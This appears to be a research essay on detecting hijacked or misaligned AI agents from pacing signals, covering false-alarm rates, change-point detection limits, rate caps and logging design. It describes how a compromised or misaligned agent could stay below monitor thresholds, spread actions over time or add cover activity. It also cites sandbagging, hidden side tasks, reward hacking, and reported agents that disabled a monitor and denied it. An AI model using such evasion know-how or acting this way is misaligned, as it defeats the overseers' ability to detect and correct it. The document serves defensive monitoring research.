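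Training can remove the need for any deliberation. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* let its red team train a model to underperform unless its prompt contained a password, partly because future systems may not need written reasoning to decide when or how to underperform. The researchers think this assumption is probably too pessimistic for current systems.

Sabotage by omission is even harder to detect from pacing, because a skipped action leaves no timestamp. Suppose an agent reviews a program for security flaws, finds four and reports three. It opened the same files and ran the same searches as an honest agent, and its report is one paragraph shorter. If it decided in its reasoning to leave out the fourth flaw, that might have taken 20 tokens, but Codex steps in the TraceLab logs average about 170 tokens and vary widely. Skipping a test makes a slightly larger difference of one tool call.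 But a healthy agent might skip the same test because it judged the change trivial, and the two logs would be identical.

To catch an omission, the operator has to know what the log should contain. A rule that the test suite must run before the agent finishes would catch the skipped test, but it checks content because it depends on which command the agent ran. This kind of check also wouldn't catch the missing fourth flaw unless somebody had planted that flaw to test the agent.

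Even a hidden task that requires extra action may require very little. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) ran agents on ordinary tasks and gave some of them a secret side task as well. In one run, a user back from a trip asked the agent to pay friends what they were owed. At step 32 the agent scheduled a payment of 5,000 to an account the user hadn't mentioned, with a note about resort fees. An agent paying several people makes similar calls anyway.

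### Could an operator rely on either direction?

A rough calculation shows how far the best case would get. Suppose that deception doubles an agent's deliberation length, as lying did for GPT-OSS. In TraceLab, the 99th percentile of Codex's output per step was 19 times the median. If reasoning tokens are spread as widely, and their logarithms follow a bell curve, that curve has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of ln 19 / 2.33, or 1.27. Then

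$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln 2}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.65$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a false-positive rate of 1%, the operator would catch about 4% of the deceptive steps. An operator who didn't know which direction to expect would have to watch for unusually short reasoning too, and at the same false-positive rate recall would fall to about 2%.

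An agent that lies about one test result has no reason to think twice as long for the next fifty steps. A doubling that lasted that long would stand out if the steps were independent, but it may only mean that the agent has reached a harder part of the task.

Each model would also need its own baseline. In *Lie to Me* (2026), median reasoning length ranged from 827 tokens for one model to 3,818 for another, a larger ratio than any that lying produced in the experiment by Morales and colleagues. Step counts also vary by model. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' two test environments, Kimi K3 averaged about 40 steps per run, Qwen3.5-397B 66 and Nemotron-3 Ultra 94, counting honest and side-task runs together.

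Differences in length can also come from how researchers made their examples. In the training data for *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026), the cheating responses have a median of 805 words and the honest ones about 1,080. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote both kinds on request and tended to exceed the length requested for the honest ones, so the difference may not support the shortcut prediction. The paper warns that a classifier could learn to use the length. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and number of messages in their training data to keep their detector from relying on them.

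An operator cannot assume that a hidden or changed goal will consistently make an agent's reasoning longer or shorter. Lying on instruction usually lengthens reasoning, exploiting an easy loophole can shorten it or leave it unchanged, and omitting information may not affect it.

The comparisons that did find clear differences included an honest run of the same model on the same question, which an operator usually lacks. An operator who suspects a web page can remove it and run the task again, but can't do the same with the model's own goal. Another model would make a poor reference because its runs may normally be several times longer or shorter, and a second copy of the same model would probably have the same goal.

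## How many pacing alarms would be false?

A pacing monitor that catches most hijacks can still raise mostly false alarms, because healthy sessions vastly outnumber hijacked ones. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes this argument about systems that detect computer break-ins. People tend to judge an alarm by the detector's accuracy and forget how rare break-ins are, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

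### Ten hijacks in 10,000 sessions

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions a day, 10 of them hijacked, and uses a monitor with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. The monitor catches 8 hijacks and also flags about 100 of the 9,990 healthy sessions. Only 8 of its roughly 108 alarms are therefore real, a precision of about 7%.

A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic. The ten-feature detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested on AgentDrift flagged 28% of harmless sessions at about the same recall. That rate would produce more than 2,800 false alarms a day here.

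For an alarm to have even odds of being real, false alarms would have to fall to 8 a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.08% (8 in 9,990).

Better recall would barely improve precision. Catching all ten hijacks would raise it only from 7% to 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 14%.

It also takes a lot of data to show that a monitor is this good. To be 95% confident that the false-positive rate is below 0.08%, the operator would need about 3,700 healthy sessions without a single false alarm. The full-text detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues flagged none of 825 harmless test sessions, which shows only that its false-positive rate on such sessions is probably below about 0.4%.

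Everything here depends on the base rate, and nobody has published a good estimate of how often real agents get hijacked. With the same monitor and 10,000 sessions a day:

| Hijacked sessions per day | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | False-positive rate needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% | 0.08% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8% | 0.008% |

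Axelsson's own example was a small computer network that logged 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that caught both would need a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of one in 1,000, it would raise about 100 false alarms a day and only about 2% of its alarms would be real. Axelsson expected that people would by then have stopped caring when the alarm went off.

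The effect of false alarms on analysts matters as much as their number. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per alarm, 108 alarms take 27 hours, which is more than three people can work in a normal day, and about 25 of those hours would go to checking healthy sessions. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff react to frequent false alarms, but research on power stations and factories suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device well before half its alarms were false.

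In an experiment somewhat closer to the case of agents, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing such prompts with an automated check, the testers had nothing of their own at risk, and approving a prompt is quicker and more mechanical than investigating an alarm. Still, a drop that large is a bad sign for any plan that has people reading a hundred mostly false alarms a day.

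### What a second signal adds

An operator could wait for two signals to agree. An alarm from the monitor above has a likelihood ratio of 80 (80% divided by 1%). Suppose a second monitor is just as good, and that the two are independent, meaning that an alarm from one makes an alarm from the other no likelier among healthy sessions, or among hijacked ones. The odds then multiply:

$$\frac{10}{9{,}990} \times 80 \times 80 \approx 6.4$$

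One alarm gives a probability of about 7%, and two give about 86%. In sessions per day, both monitors would flag 6.4 of the 10 hijacks and only one healthy session. (The price is recall, which falls from 80% to 64% if the operator ignores single alarms.)

Pacing signals are rarely independent. A hard task makes an agent deliberate longer, call more tools and take more steps, so one harmless cause can set off the alarms for all three at once.

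To see how much this matters, suppose that 2% of healthy sessions involve a very hard task, and that each monitor flags 40% of these. Let each monitor flag only 0.2% of the other healthy sessions, so its overall false-positive rate is still 1%. The two monitors will now agree on about 32 healthy sessions a day instead of one:

$$9{,}990 \times (0.02 \times 0.4^2 + 0.98 \times 0.002^2) \approx 32$$

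The first alarm has a likelihood ratio of 80. Once it has gone off, the second has a ratio of only 2.5, because the first has already picked out the sessions with hard tasks. Precision when both go off is therefore 17%. An operator who treated the alarms as independent and multiplied 80 by 80 would put it at 86%.

Even monitors that read an agent's actions can share mistakes. Abbasi and colleagues ran the AlignmentCheck monitor on two different language models and measured the agreement between the two versions with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.69. Some agreement is expected because both versions are often right, but by a rough calculation from their hit and false-alarm rates, independent mistakes would give a kappa of at most about 0.5.

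A pacing alarm works best alongside a signal that has different innocent causes. A hard task might well explain both a long deliberation and forty extra tool calls, but it is much less likely to explain an email to an address nobody in the company has used before.

### Hard negatives

A false-positive rate also depends on which harmless sessions went into the test. Hard negatives are harmless sessions that resemble attacks. For a pacing monitor, these would include sessions with long retry loops or a sudden switch to a much larger task.

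Abbasi and colleagues measured the difference on AgentDrift. Their detector based on ten features and tool names flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of the hard negatives. At a 2% attack rate, the same detector facing the same attacks would have a precision of 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives.

The same thing can happen in the worked case. If the 1% false-positive rate came from a test on ordinary sessions, and a tenth of real sessions are hard negatives that the monitor flags 10% of the time, the overall false-positive rate is 1.9%. The operator gets 190 false alarms a day, and 4% of all alarms are correct. A detector's advertised figures therefore mean little without a description of the harmless sessions used to measure them.

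*Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows* (Del Rosario, 2025) gives an extreme example and is the source of the 66.7% false-positive rate that Zavrak cites. Del Rosario trained a language model to classify timestamped logs of agents' actions as benign, suspicious or malicious. The model labeled 10 of 15 harmless workflows malicious and the other 5 suspicious. One of the 10 queried a database, made a PDF and emailed the report, which the model classified as data theft. It also classified a routine disk-space check as an attempt to exhaust the system's resources.

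The model called 9 of the 15 real attacks malicious, but also 10 of the 15 logs without attacks, so a "malicious" verdict had a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.667, or 0.9. Taken literally, this means the verdict makes an attack slightly less likely. Counting "suspicious" as an alarm too doesn't help, because the model rated all 30 logs either "suspicious" or "malicious".

With only fifteen workflows tested, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 38% to 88%. The cause seems clear. Del Rosario estimates that about 90% of the training data concerned attacks, so the model was trained on few examples of ordinary multi-step work and classified almost any sequence of actions as a threat. Telling it that most business workflows are harmless, and showing it examples, changed none of the totals. The same model raised these false alarms even though it had answered 74% of a set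 of multiple-choice security questions correctly.

### What security teams see

No company seems to have published figures for pacing alarms, but there are some for conventional security alerts that coding agents and other AI tools set off. Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed about 73,000 such alerts from the customers of Intezer, a security company:

| Finding | Share of AI-related alerts |
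|---|---|
| Noise: legitimate activity | 94.1% |
| Risk: unsafe use, but no compromise | 5.8% |
| Real attack | 0.02% |

The last row comes to about 15 alerts. None of the confirmed attacks came from a company's own agent. Most were phishing emails that used the names of AI products as bait, so the data appears to contain no hijacked agents.

Intezer sells software that sorts alerts automatically, so it benefits if companies think they have too many to sort by hand. It may also have dismissed some real hijacks as noise, and it would have no way of knowing. The alerts came from rules about what a program did, many of them written before AI agents existed, so a monitor with a baseline for agents might do better. Precision also depends on what the operator wants to find. If unsafe use, such as running an agent with its permission prompts switched off, counts as a real finding, about 6% of the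 alerts were useful.

Sophos's *When AI agents look like attackers* uses a week of data from June 2026 to show what some of these false alarms look like. Sophos sells computer protection, so it has a reason to present its rules as working well. In one case, Codex was trying to download the Python installer from Python's official website. Sophos's software blocked the tool it used, so the agent tried several variations and then switched to another tool, all within about ten minutes. Both tools are common in real attacks. Sophos notes that switching methods after a block used to distinguish a human intruder from a simple script, but that harmless agents now do it routinely. A pacing monitor would record a burst of failed calls followed by a change of tool, which is close to what a hijacked agent without the right permissions would produce.

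Monitors that can read what agents do can have much lower alarm rates. IT Brief Australia, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests by staff, set off a moderate-severity alert, and no real conversation set off the most severe kind. That is an alert on less than 0.01% of runs, compared with 0.08% in the worked case. The monitor caught every incident that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many incidents both the employees and the monitor missed.

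### When a false alarm is cheap

A precision of 7% may be good enough if the alarm only triggers a further check by another program. The case against imprecise alarms depends on the assumption that a person investigates each one.

In the worked case, the second program would read 108 of the 10,000 daily sessions, or about 1.1%. If reading an average session costs 20 cents, that is about $22 a day instead of $2,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because a pacing monitor tends to flag long sessions. If the flagged sessions were ten times as long as average and cost ten times as much to read, the daily bill would be about $216, or 11% of the cost of reading every session.

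To estimate the benefit, suppose the second program is AlignmentCheck running on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On AgentDojo, it flagged 88.3% of hijacked runs and 3.8% of harmless ones. If its mistakes are independent of the pacing monitor's, the daily figures are:

| | Sessions read closely | Hijacks flagged (of 10) | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pacing monitor alone | 0 | 8.0 | 100 | 7% |
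| AlignmentCheck on every session | 10,000 | 8.8 | 380 | 2% |
| AlignmentCheck on flagged sessions only | 108 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 65% |

People would then have about 11 alarms a day to investigate, most of them real. But on AgentDrift, AlignmentCheck flagged 31.3% of harmless sessions. At that rate, there would be 31 false alarms a day, and only 18% of alarms would be real. Results in practice may be closer to these, because AgentDrift includes harmless sessions that look compromised, and a pacing monitor would send AlignmentCheck the most unusual healthy sessions.

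AI companies already use quick filters in this way, though not on pacing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check with two stages. The first quickly decides whether to block an action, and the second reasons carefully about only the actions that the first would block. On 10,000 real tool calls, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second reduced this to 0.4%. But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real examples and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic ones.

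The remaining false alarms are cheap too, since a blocked agent usually just tries another way.

The 0.4% is a rate per action, however, so it isn't directly comparable to a rate per session. If every call went through the check and its errors were independent, a healthy session with 25 calls, the TraceLab median, would have about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. With 176 calls, the chance would be about 50%. Similarly, a pacing monitor that tests every five-minute window can have a low false-positive rate per window but a high one over a long session.

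A similar two-stage design screens conversations with Claude for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this design uses 40 times less computation than running an earlier, more compute-intensive classifier on everything, and that it refuses only 0.05% of production traffic. According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first stage is a probe of the model's internal activity that takes very little computation, and the whole system adds about 1% to computing costs. A pacing monitor would also take little computation, but it would have far less information than such a probe.

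The second look can't catch a hijack that the pacing monitor never flagged, and this is a bigger problem than the false alarms. An 80% recall is plausible for attacks that make an agent do a lot of extra work, but for hijacks of only one or two steps, it could be nearer the 8% that a simple classifier achieved on AgentDrift. At that recall and a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor would flag about 100 sessions a day, containing on average 0.8 of the 10 hijacks. That is still eight times as many as the operator would find by reading 100 random sessions, but more than nine hijacks a day would be missed.

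## Can an attacker or a misaligned agent keep a normal pace?

The estimates so far assume that a compromised agent does not try to look normal. Intrusion researchers have long known that attackers can imitate the behaviour a detector treats as normal. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assume an attacker who knows the detector's model and threshold and always stays below that threshold. Recall against such an attacker is zero by definition, so a defender has to estimate how long a small change can go unnoticed and how much harm it can do in that time.

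### How long a small change stays hidden

A lower limit on detection delay applies to every change-point test. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) gives it as roughly

$$\text{expected delay} \approx \frac{\ln \gamma}{D}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the average number of windows between false alarms that the operator will tolerate, and $D$ is the average information each window gives about the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) explains that the operator has to collect $\ln \gamma$ units of evidence before raising an alarm, and each window supplies $D$ of them. CUSUM, the running-sum test, comes close to this limit if the operator tunes it to the right shift.

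For Poisson counts that rise from an average of $r_0$ to $r_1$,

$$D = r_1 \ln\frac{r_1}{r_0} - (r_1 - r_0)$$

The earlier agent normally makes 10 calls every five minutes, with one false alarm every 11.5 days, or about 3,300 windows, so $\ln \gamma$ is 8.1. After a rise to 15 calls, each window adds 1.08 units, and the alarm should come after 7 or 8 windows. After a rise to 11, each window adds only 0.048 units, and detection takes about 170 windows, or 14 hours, even for a test tuned to exactly that rise.

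The delay grows this fast because the extra calls have to stand out from random variation. Over $n$ windows, a shift of $\delta$ calls adds $n\delta$ calls to the total, while the total's standard deviation is $\sqrt{n r_0}$. The ratio of the two is

$$\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{n r_0}} = \delta\sqrt{\frac{n}{r_0}}$$

If the shift is a fifth as large, $n$ has to be 25 times as large to keep the ratio the same. The delay therefore grows with the inverse square of the shift. (In the example it grows by a factor of 22, because the rule is exact only for small shifts.)

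The logarithmic formula is too pessimistic for very small shifts, though. A test tuned to a small shift also takes longer to raise a false alarm, so the operator can afford a lower limit. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, use exact expressions for a continuous version of the problem, which give the finer estimates below:

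| New rate per window | Delay by the simple formula | Finer estimate | Extra calls before the alarm (finer estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 37 minutes | 33 minutes | 33 |
| 12 | 3.6 hours | 2.4 hours | 58 |
| 11 | 14 hours | 7 hours | 85 |

So the slower intruder takes longer to catch and gets more done before the alarm. Below a certain pace, though, an alarm comes no sooner than a false alarm would have, so slowing down further only reduces what the intruder gets done. Ramtin and colleagues show that the maximum total harm before detection is proportional to $\sqrt{\gamma}$. With these numbers, the maximum is roughly 140 extra calls, and halving it would mean accepting four times as many false alarms.

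Their later paper, *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026), extends the analysis to separate measurements. It covers the exponential distribution, a standard model for the gaps between independent events, so the same kind of limit should apply to a monitor that measures latency instead of counts.

Real agents would be harder to monitor than the table suggests, because they work in bursts. If the variance is 40 instead of 10, as in the earlier example of bursty counts, the finer estimate for a rise to 11 increases from 7 hours to about 20.

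A more informative measurement can shorten the detection delay much more than a better test can. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* combines 33 numbers from each token into a signal that provides about 3.5 units of evidence per token. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay for this signal is 1.3 tokens.

### Delays and cover traffic

The clearest theory about disguising activity by changing its timing comes from research on stepping stones, the hacked computers through which intruders relay their connections. An intruder can briefly delay each packet to hide the link between the incoming and outgoing connections, but someone typing commands can tolerate only so much delay. Donoho, Flesia and colleagues (2002) use this limit to detect the link in *Multiscale Stepping-Stone Detection*. Bounded delays scramble the short-term timing pattern but leave the long-term pattern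 mostly intact, so a defender who observes for long enough can still match the two connections.

If we count packets in fixed time windows and no packet is delayed by more than 10 seconds, only packets from the last 10 seconds of a window can move into the next one. That is at most about 3% of the packets in a five-minute window of steady traffic, but it could be all of them in a ten-second window.

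An intruder can also add meaningless packets as cover. Later proofs set bounds on how much cover traffic is needed to defeat detection and how many packets a defender needs to observe. *Packet scheduling against stepping-stone attacks with chaff* (He, Venkitasubramaniam and Tong, 2006) considers a network that randomises when it sends packets. In such a network, an intruder who can delay packets only up to a limit and wants to escape detection completely must add so much cover traffic that the useful share of the traffic shrinks exponentially with the number of computers on the route.

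Detection has been less reliable in practice than in theory. Clausen, Gibson and Aspinall (2020), in *Evading Stepping-Stone Detection with Enough Chaff*, tested eight detection methods and found none reliable against suitable cover traffic. Mathews, Wright and Hopper (2026), in *Tracing the Chain*, report better results with a newer neural network, which had a recall above 99% at a false-positive rate of 0.1% for most of the protocols they tried in simulated traffic. Padding hardly affected its performance, but modest random delays reduced it considerably. This doesn't contradict the theory, which assumes the defender can watch for as long as necessary, while a working detector has to decide from a limited recording.

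Some of this theory applies to AI agents that an outsider steers with live messages. But unlike a person at a keyboard, an agent doesn't get impatient. If it can wait hours before acting, the defender may need days of records, and most sessions end long before that. The theory doesn't help against a hijack that needs no messages after the planted instruction, because there is no second stream to match.

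### What staying slow costs

Suppose a theft needs 60 extra calls. At five extra calls per window, it takes an hour, and the CUSUM will probably raise an alarm before the theft is complete. At one extra call per window, it takes five hours. Detection at that rate takes seven hours on average, so the thief has a good chance of finishing before the alarm.

But taking five hours creates other risks for the thief. If the agent's login expires after two hours, the thief can make only 24 of the 60 calls. If the session has a time limit, the thief has to finish within it or continue in another session. The median coding session in TraceLab lasted about five minutes, long enough for one extra call at this pace.

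Other detectors also get more chances. If they have an independent 5% chance of noticing the theft in any given hour, the total chance over $t$ hours is

$$1 - 0.95^t$$

which is 5% for the one-hour theft and 23% for the five-hour one. (A detector that reacts to each suspicious call, whatever its timing, has 60 chances either way.)

An agent could keep its total at 10 calls per window by doing less of its assigned work. If one call in ten went to another purpose, the assigned task would take about 11% longer. Ordinary variation would easily hide that on a single task, but an operator who tracks calls per task might notice it over hundreds of similar tasks, even though the calls per minute never changed.

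These disadvantages matter most to somebody in a hurry. An agent that runs for months with permanent credentials and little other monitoring loses very little by staying slow.

### Limiting harm without detecting it

A rate cap refuses actions beyond a fixed number, so it limits harm whether or not anyone notices an attack. If $c$ is the number of actions allowed per day, $T$ the number of days until the agent loses its access, and $m$ the most harm one action can do, then

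$$\text{harm} \le c \times T \times m$$

Suppose an agent normally opens 20 customer records a day and a limit blocks it from opening more than 50. If a weekly audit would reveal the misuse, a thief who never triggers an alarm gets at most 350 records, or 0.35% of a database of 100,000.

The cap has to be high enough for busy but healthy agents. The number of tool calls varies so much that a cap on all of them has to be very loose, but a cap on exports or payments can be much tighter. The cap also has to cover everything that shares the resource, because a per-agent cap does little against hundreds of agents working together, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

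An alarm threshold can work as a softer cap, because an attacker must stay below it to avoid detection. Urbina and colleagues therefore propose judging detectors by comparing the most harm an undetected attacker can do per unit of time with the average time between false alarms. They found that tests that take past readings into account, such as CUSUM, usually limited harm better than tests that judge each reading separately.

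In one experiment, an attacker falsified the level sensor of a tank in a small water-treatment plant. When the detector used a test with no memory, the attacker could make the tank overflow undetected unless the operator accepted many false alarms. CUSUM prevented a spill at a setting that gave about one false alarm every three hours. A more accurate model of normal behaviour also slowed the attacker, who needed over five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic against the best model and under three against a simpler one.

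For the agent that makes 10 calls per window, the earlier single-window alarm goes off at 23 calls. An agent with perfect control of its pace could therefore add 12 calls to every window, or about 3,460 a day. The CUSUM subtracts 12.3 calls per window and has a limit of 20. To stay below that limit, the agent can add at most about 690 calls in the first day, assuming that its assigned work continues at the usual rate. If the counts are Poisson, the two methods produce false alarms at about the same rate. The CUSUM allows only about a fifth as many extra calls, but 690 calls are still enough to do a great deal of harm.

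Pace caps and alarms don't help when a single action is enough to cause the harm. One payment to the wrong account or one email containing a password uses almost none of an agent's daily allowance, and it doesn't need to be spread over time to avoid an alarm. The defender has to reduce $m$ in the formula, for example by limiting the size of payments, which requires looking at what each action is.

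### Can a model control its own pace?

An outsider who plants instructions in a web page usually doesn't know which agent will read them, what else it will be doing, or what its operator considers normal, so matching the agent's baseline is partly luck. But an attacker can learn something by buying the same commercial agents, and can sometimes distort a measurement without knowing the baseline, as with the longer planted text in AgentDrift.

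An agent with a goal of its own may be better able than an attacker to keep a normal pace. Its context contains its earlier actions and perhaps timestamps, and its instructions may mention that somebody is monitoring it. But knowing the normal pace helps little if the agent can't control how fast it acts.

Garikaparthi (2026) points out in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* that a model observes tokens rather than elapsed time. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) suggests that a model could work out how long it has been writing from the number of tokens. To do this, it would need to know its own speed, which changes with server load. An agent with tools can check a clock instead.

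*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested how well agents can work for a requested length of time. It gave three agents 222 tasks, with three different requested times per task, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours.

| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical factor by which it missed | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.18 | 12.1× |
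| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.77 | 5.0× |
| Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.86 | 1.9× |

When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko swapped the software that Astra and Fable ran in, most of the difference in pacing followed the model. Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the time requested. In one run, it was given 75 seconds to answer a hard question, but it thought for ten minutes before first checking the clock and answered after fifteen.

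At least one current agent can therefore control its total running time quite well. Imitating a normal pace is harder, because the agent must also reproduce the irregular pattern of steps and pauses. In 14 of the 158 runs whose transcripts could be classified, Astra appeared to finish and then slept until the time was nearly up. In 74 others, it went back over earlier work. A monitor that measured only total duration could not tell these two behaviors apart, but a sleep command shows up as a long tool call with no model activity.

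There is also evidence that models can regulate how long they reason. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan and colleagues told models to reason for a set number of sentences. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko cite work that used reinforcement learning to teach a model to control the length of its reasoning. They also cite a finding that larger models have more control over their reasoning in general, and they expect control over timing to improve too.

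These models were following an open request, so the results show ability rather than an inclination to hide. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko say that neither stopping early nor sleeping is evidence of evading a monitor. However, they mention a public investigation of agents that used an outside signal to find out when their runs would end. The agents are believed to come from internal OpenAI runs. Seeking out this information is a step closer to managing their pace for their own purposes.

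### If a normal pace becomes a training target

A developer might be tempted to penalise an agent during training whenever its pace sets off an alarm. In simplified form, the agent's reward would become

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - \lambda A$$

where $A$ is 1 if the alarm goes off and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. An agent that misbehaves can avoid the penalty by behaving properly, or by misbehaving at a normal pace. The formula rewards both equally. If misbehaviour also earns a higher task reward, as successful cheating does, training would favour the agent that cheats at a normal pace.

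Suppose the monitor flags 80 of 100 cheating runs before this training and raises only 5 alarms afterwards. The developer can't tell from the alarms whether the agent has mostly stopped cheating or mostly stopped looking unusual when it cheats. To find out, the developer would have to read the runs or use a measurement that played no part in the training.

Penalties for unusual pacing would also change how healthy agents behave. An agent penalised for a long but necessary debugging session may learn to give up early, and one penalised for finishing too fast may learn to pad its work. This would narrow the baseline for normal pacing without making unusual sessions any more informative.

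The pressure could also arise by accident. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko suspect that agents learn to control their running time when training emphasises instructions about duration, though they didn't test this. Developers have good commercial reasons to train for that, and for shorter reasoning and fewer tool calls. Each of these aims could give an agent more control over the quantities that a pacing monitor measures, even though none of them involves hiding anything.

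## What should be recorded, and what should follow an alarm?

An agent that can control its own pace is easier to check if somebody else keeps the record. The record can be short, since a pacing monitor needs only times, counts and enough labels to make fair comparisons:

| Record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Start and end of each model call and tool call | Separates model time, tool time and human time |
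| Start and end of each wait for approval | Keeps a person's lunch break out of tool time |
| Input, output and reasoning tokens for each model call | Measures deliberation without the effects of server load |
| Success or failure of each tool call | Reveals retry loops |
| Model version that answered, and effort setting | Explains many harmless shifts |
| Task type, assigned by the operator's software | Selects the right baseline |
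| Identifiers for agent, session and parent agent | Groups subagents with the agent that started them |

The parent identifiers in the last row are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls and starts three subagents that make 40 each. Parent identifiers let the operator see one job with 150 calls rather than four seemingly unrelated agents, none of them especially busy.

Many items on this list already have standard names. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, part of an open standard for software logs, defines fields for the agent, the conversation, each tool call and the number of reasoning tokens. It also has separate fields for the model a program requested and the model that answered, which helps when requests are routed automatically. But it has no field for effort setting, task type or parent agent, so an operator would have to add those.

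### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

If an agent can write to the clock or the log that pacing data comes from, a normal recorded pace may not be evidence of normal behavior. In the 2026 Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, but OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors ultimately see.

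An agent can also damage monitoring without trying to deceive anyone. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Agents Silenced Security Team Alerts, Removed Misalignment Monitor*, describes two incidents in which coding agents at OpenAI took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having removed a monitor. The simplest protection is to give agents credentials that can't change the monitor, its settings or its logs.

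Several systems outside the agent's container can keep parts of the record. The model's servers can count tokens, a gateway can time tool calls, and a firewall can count network connections, including those from background scripts the agent left running. The operator can then compare these records with each other and with the agent's own log. If the gateway recorded 40 calls and the agent's log lists 25, that mismatch is probably stronger evidence of trouble than any change in pace, because it has fewer innocent explanations.

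The comparison requires synchronised clocks. A coding agent's model calls often take about five seconds, so if the firewall's clock is 40 seconds off, an investigator could match a connection to a call several steps away from the one that caused it.

### What deployed systems watch

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection is close to the two-stage design in which a monitor that uses little compute selects what a more compute-intensive one reads. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, statistical models and small machine-learning models first pick out unusual sessions. A second layer reasons over those sessions and explains its verdict, and a third examines individual tool calls. The system looks for loops, oscillating retries, excessive token use, and agents that misuse tools or abandon their assigned role. It analyzes logs after the fact, so it doesn't slow the agent down,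 but it also can't block a call before it happens.

In September 2026, when the product was in private preview, *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gave an example of what it might flag. A user asks an inventory agent for 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its listing tool repeatedly until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. Nothing fails and no rule forbids it. A call count could flag this session, but someone would need to know why the user wanted the catalogue to tell whether it was theft.

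Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* warns against using the same thresholds for every agent. It suggests tracking commit rates and commands for a coding agent, outgoing email and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and query volume for a data-analysis agent. These signals are narrower than a count of all tool calls, so their baselines should be tighter, but the monitor has to identify the type of each call.

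AWS also recommends sending performance anomalies to automated investigation, behavioural ones to human review and security-related ones to immediate escalation. A change of pace could be any of the three. Since most changes of pace have harmless causes, it makes sense to start with automated checks and escalate only the changes that remain unexplained.

Microsoft monitors agents through their identities in Entra, its system for managing logins. It builds a baseline for each agent and flags failed attempts to reach forbidden resources, access to resources the agent doesn't usually use, and spikes in sign-ins. Sign-in spikes are the closest of these to a measure of pacing, but they cover only part of what an agent does, since it may make hundreds of calls after signing in once. All the detections are offline, so they too come after the event.

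None of this documentation gives recall, precision or a false-positive rate. These figures matter most where an alarm triggers an automatic block. Microsoft recommends pairing its detections with a policy that blocks risky agents, and says legitimate agents are unaffected. That could be true only if the detector never flagged a healthy agent, but Microsoft's controls include a button for marking false positives. Google plans to let customers write their own detectors and test them on past traffic, which may give those customers more useful figures than a vendor's average.

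Customers may not be ready for that yet. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that AI agents come first in companies' spending plans for behavioural security, but many teams still struggle to establish what normal agent activity is.

### One alarm from start to finish

Suppose a coding agent that fixes bugs overnight usually makes 10 tool calls every five minutes, and at 02:00 it starts making 30. The CUSUM from the earlier example, with a limit of 20, raises an alarm in the second five-minute window. By then the agent has made 60 calls instead of the usual 20.

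Software can run the first checks without anyone having to read anything. It looks up whether the model version, effort setting or task type changed around 02:00, then compares model time with tool time. For example, if each call used to take 5 seconds of model time and 25 seconds of tool time, and tool time has fallen to 5 seconds, the rate has tripled because the tests got faster. The number of calls per task should then be about the same as before, and the software can close the alarm.

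Server load is a less likely explanation, because it usually slows agents down. (The end of a long overload could still look like a speed-up if the baseline came from the slow period.)

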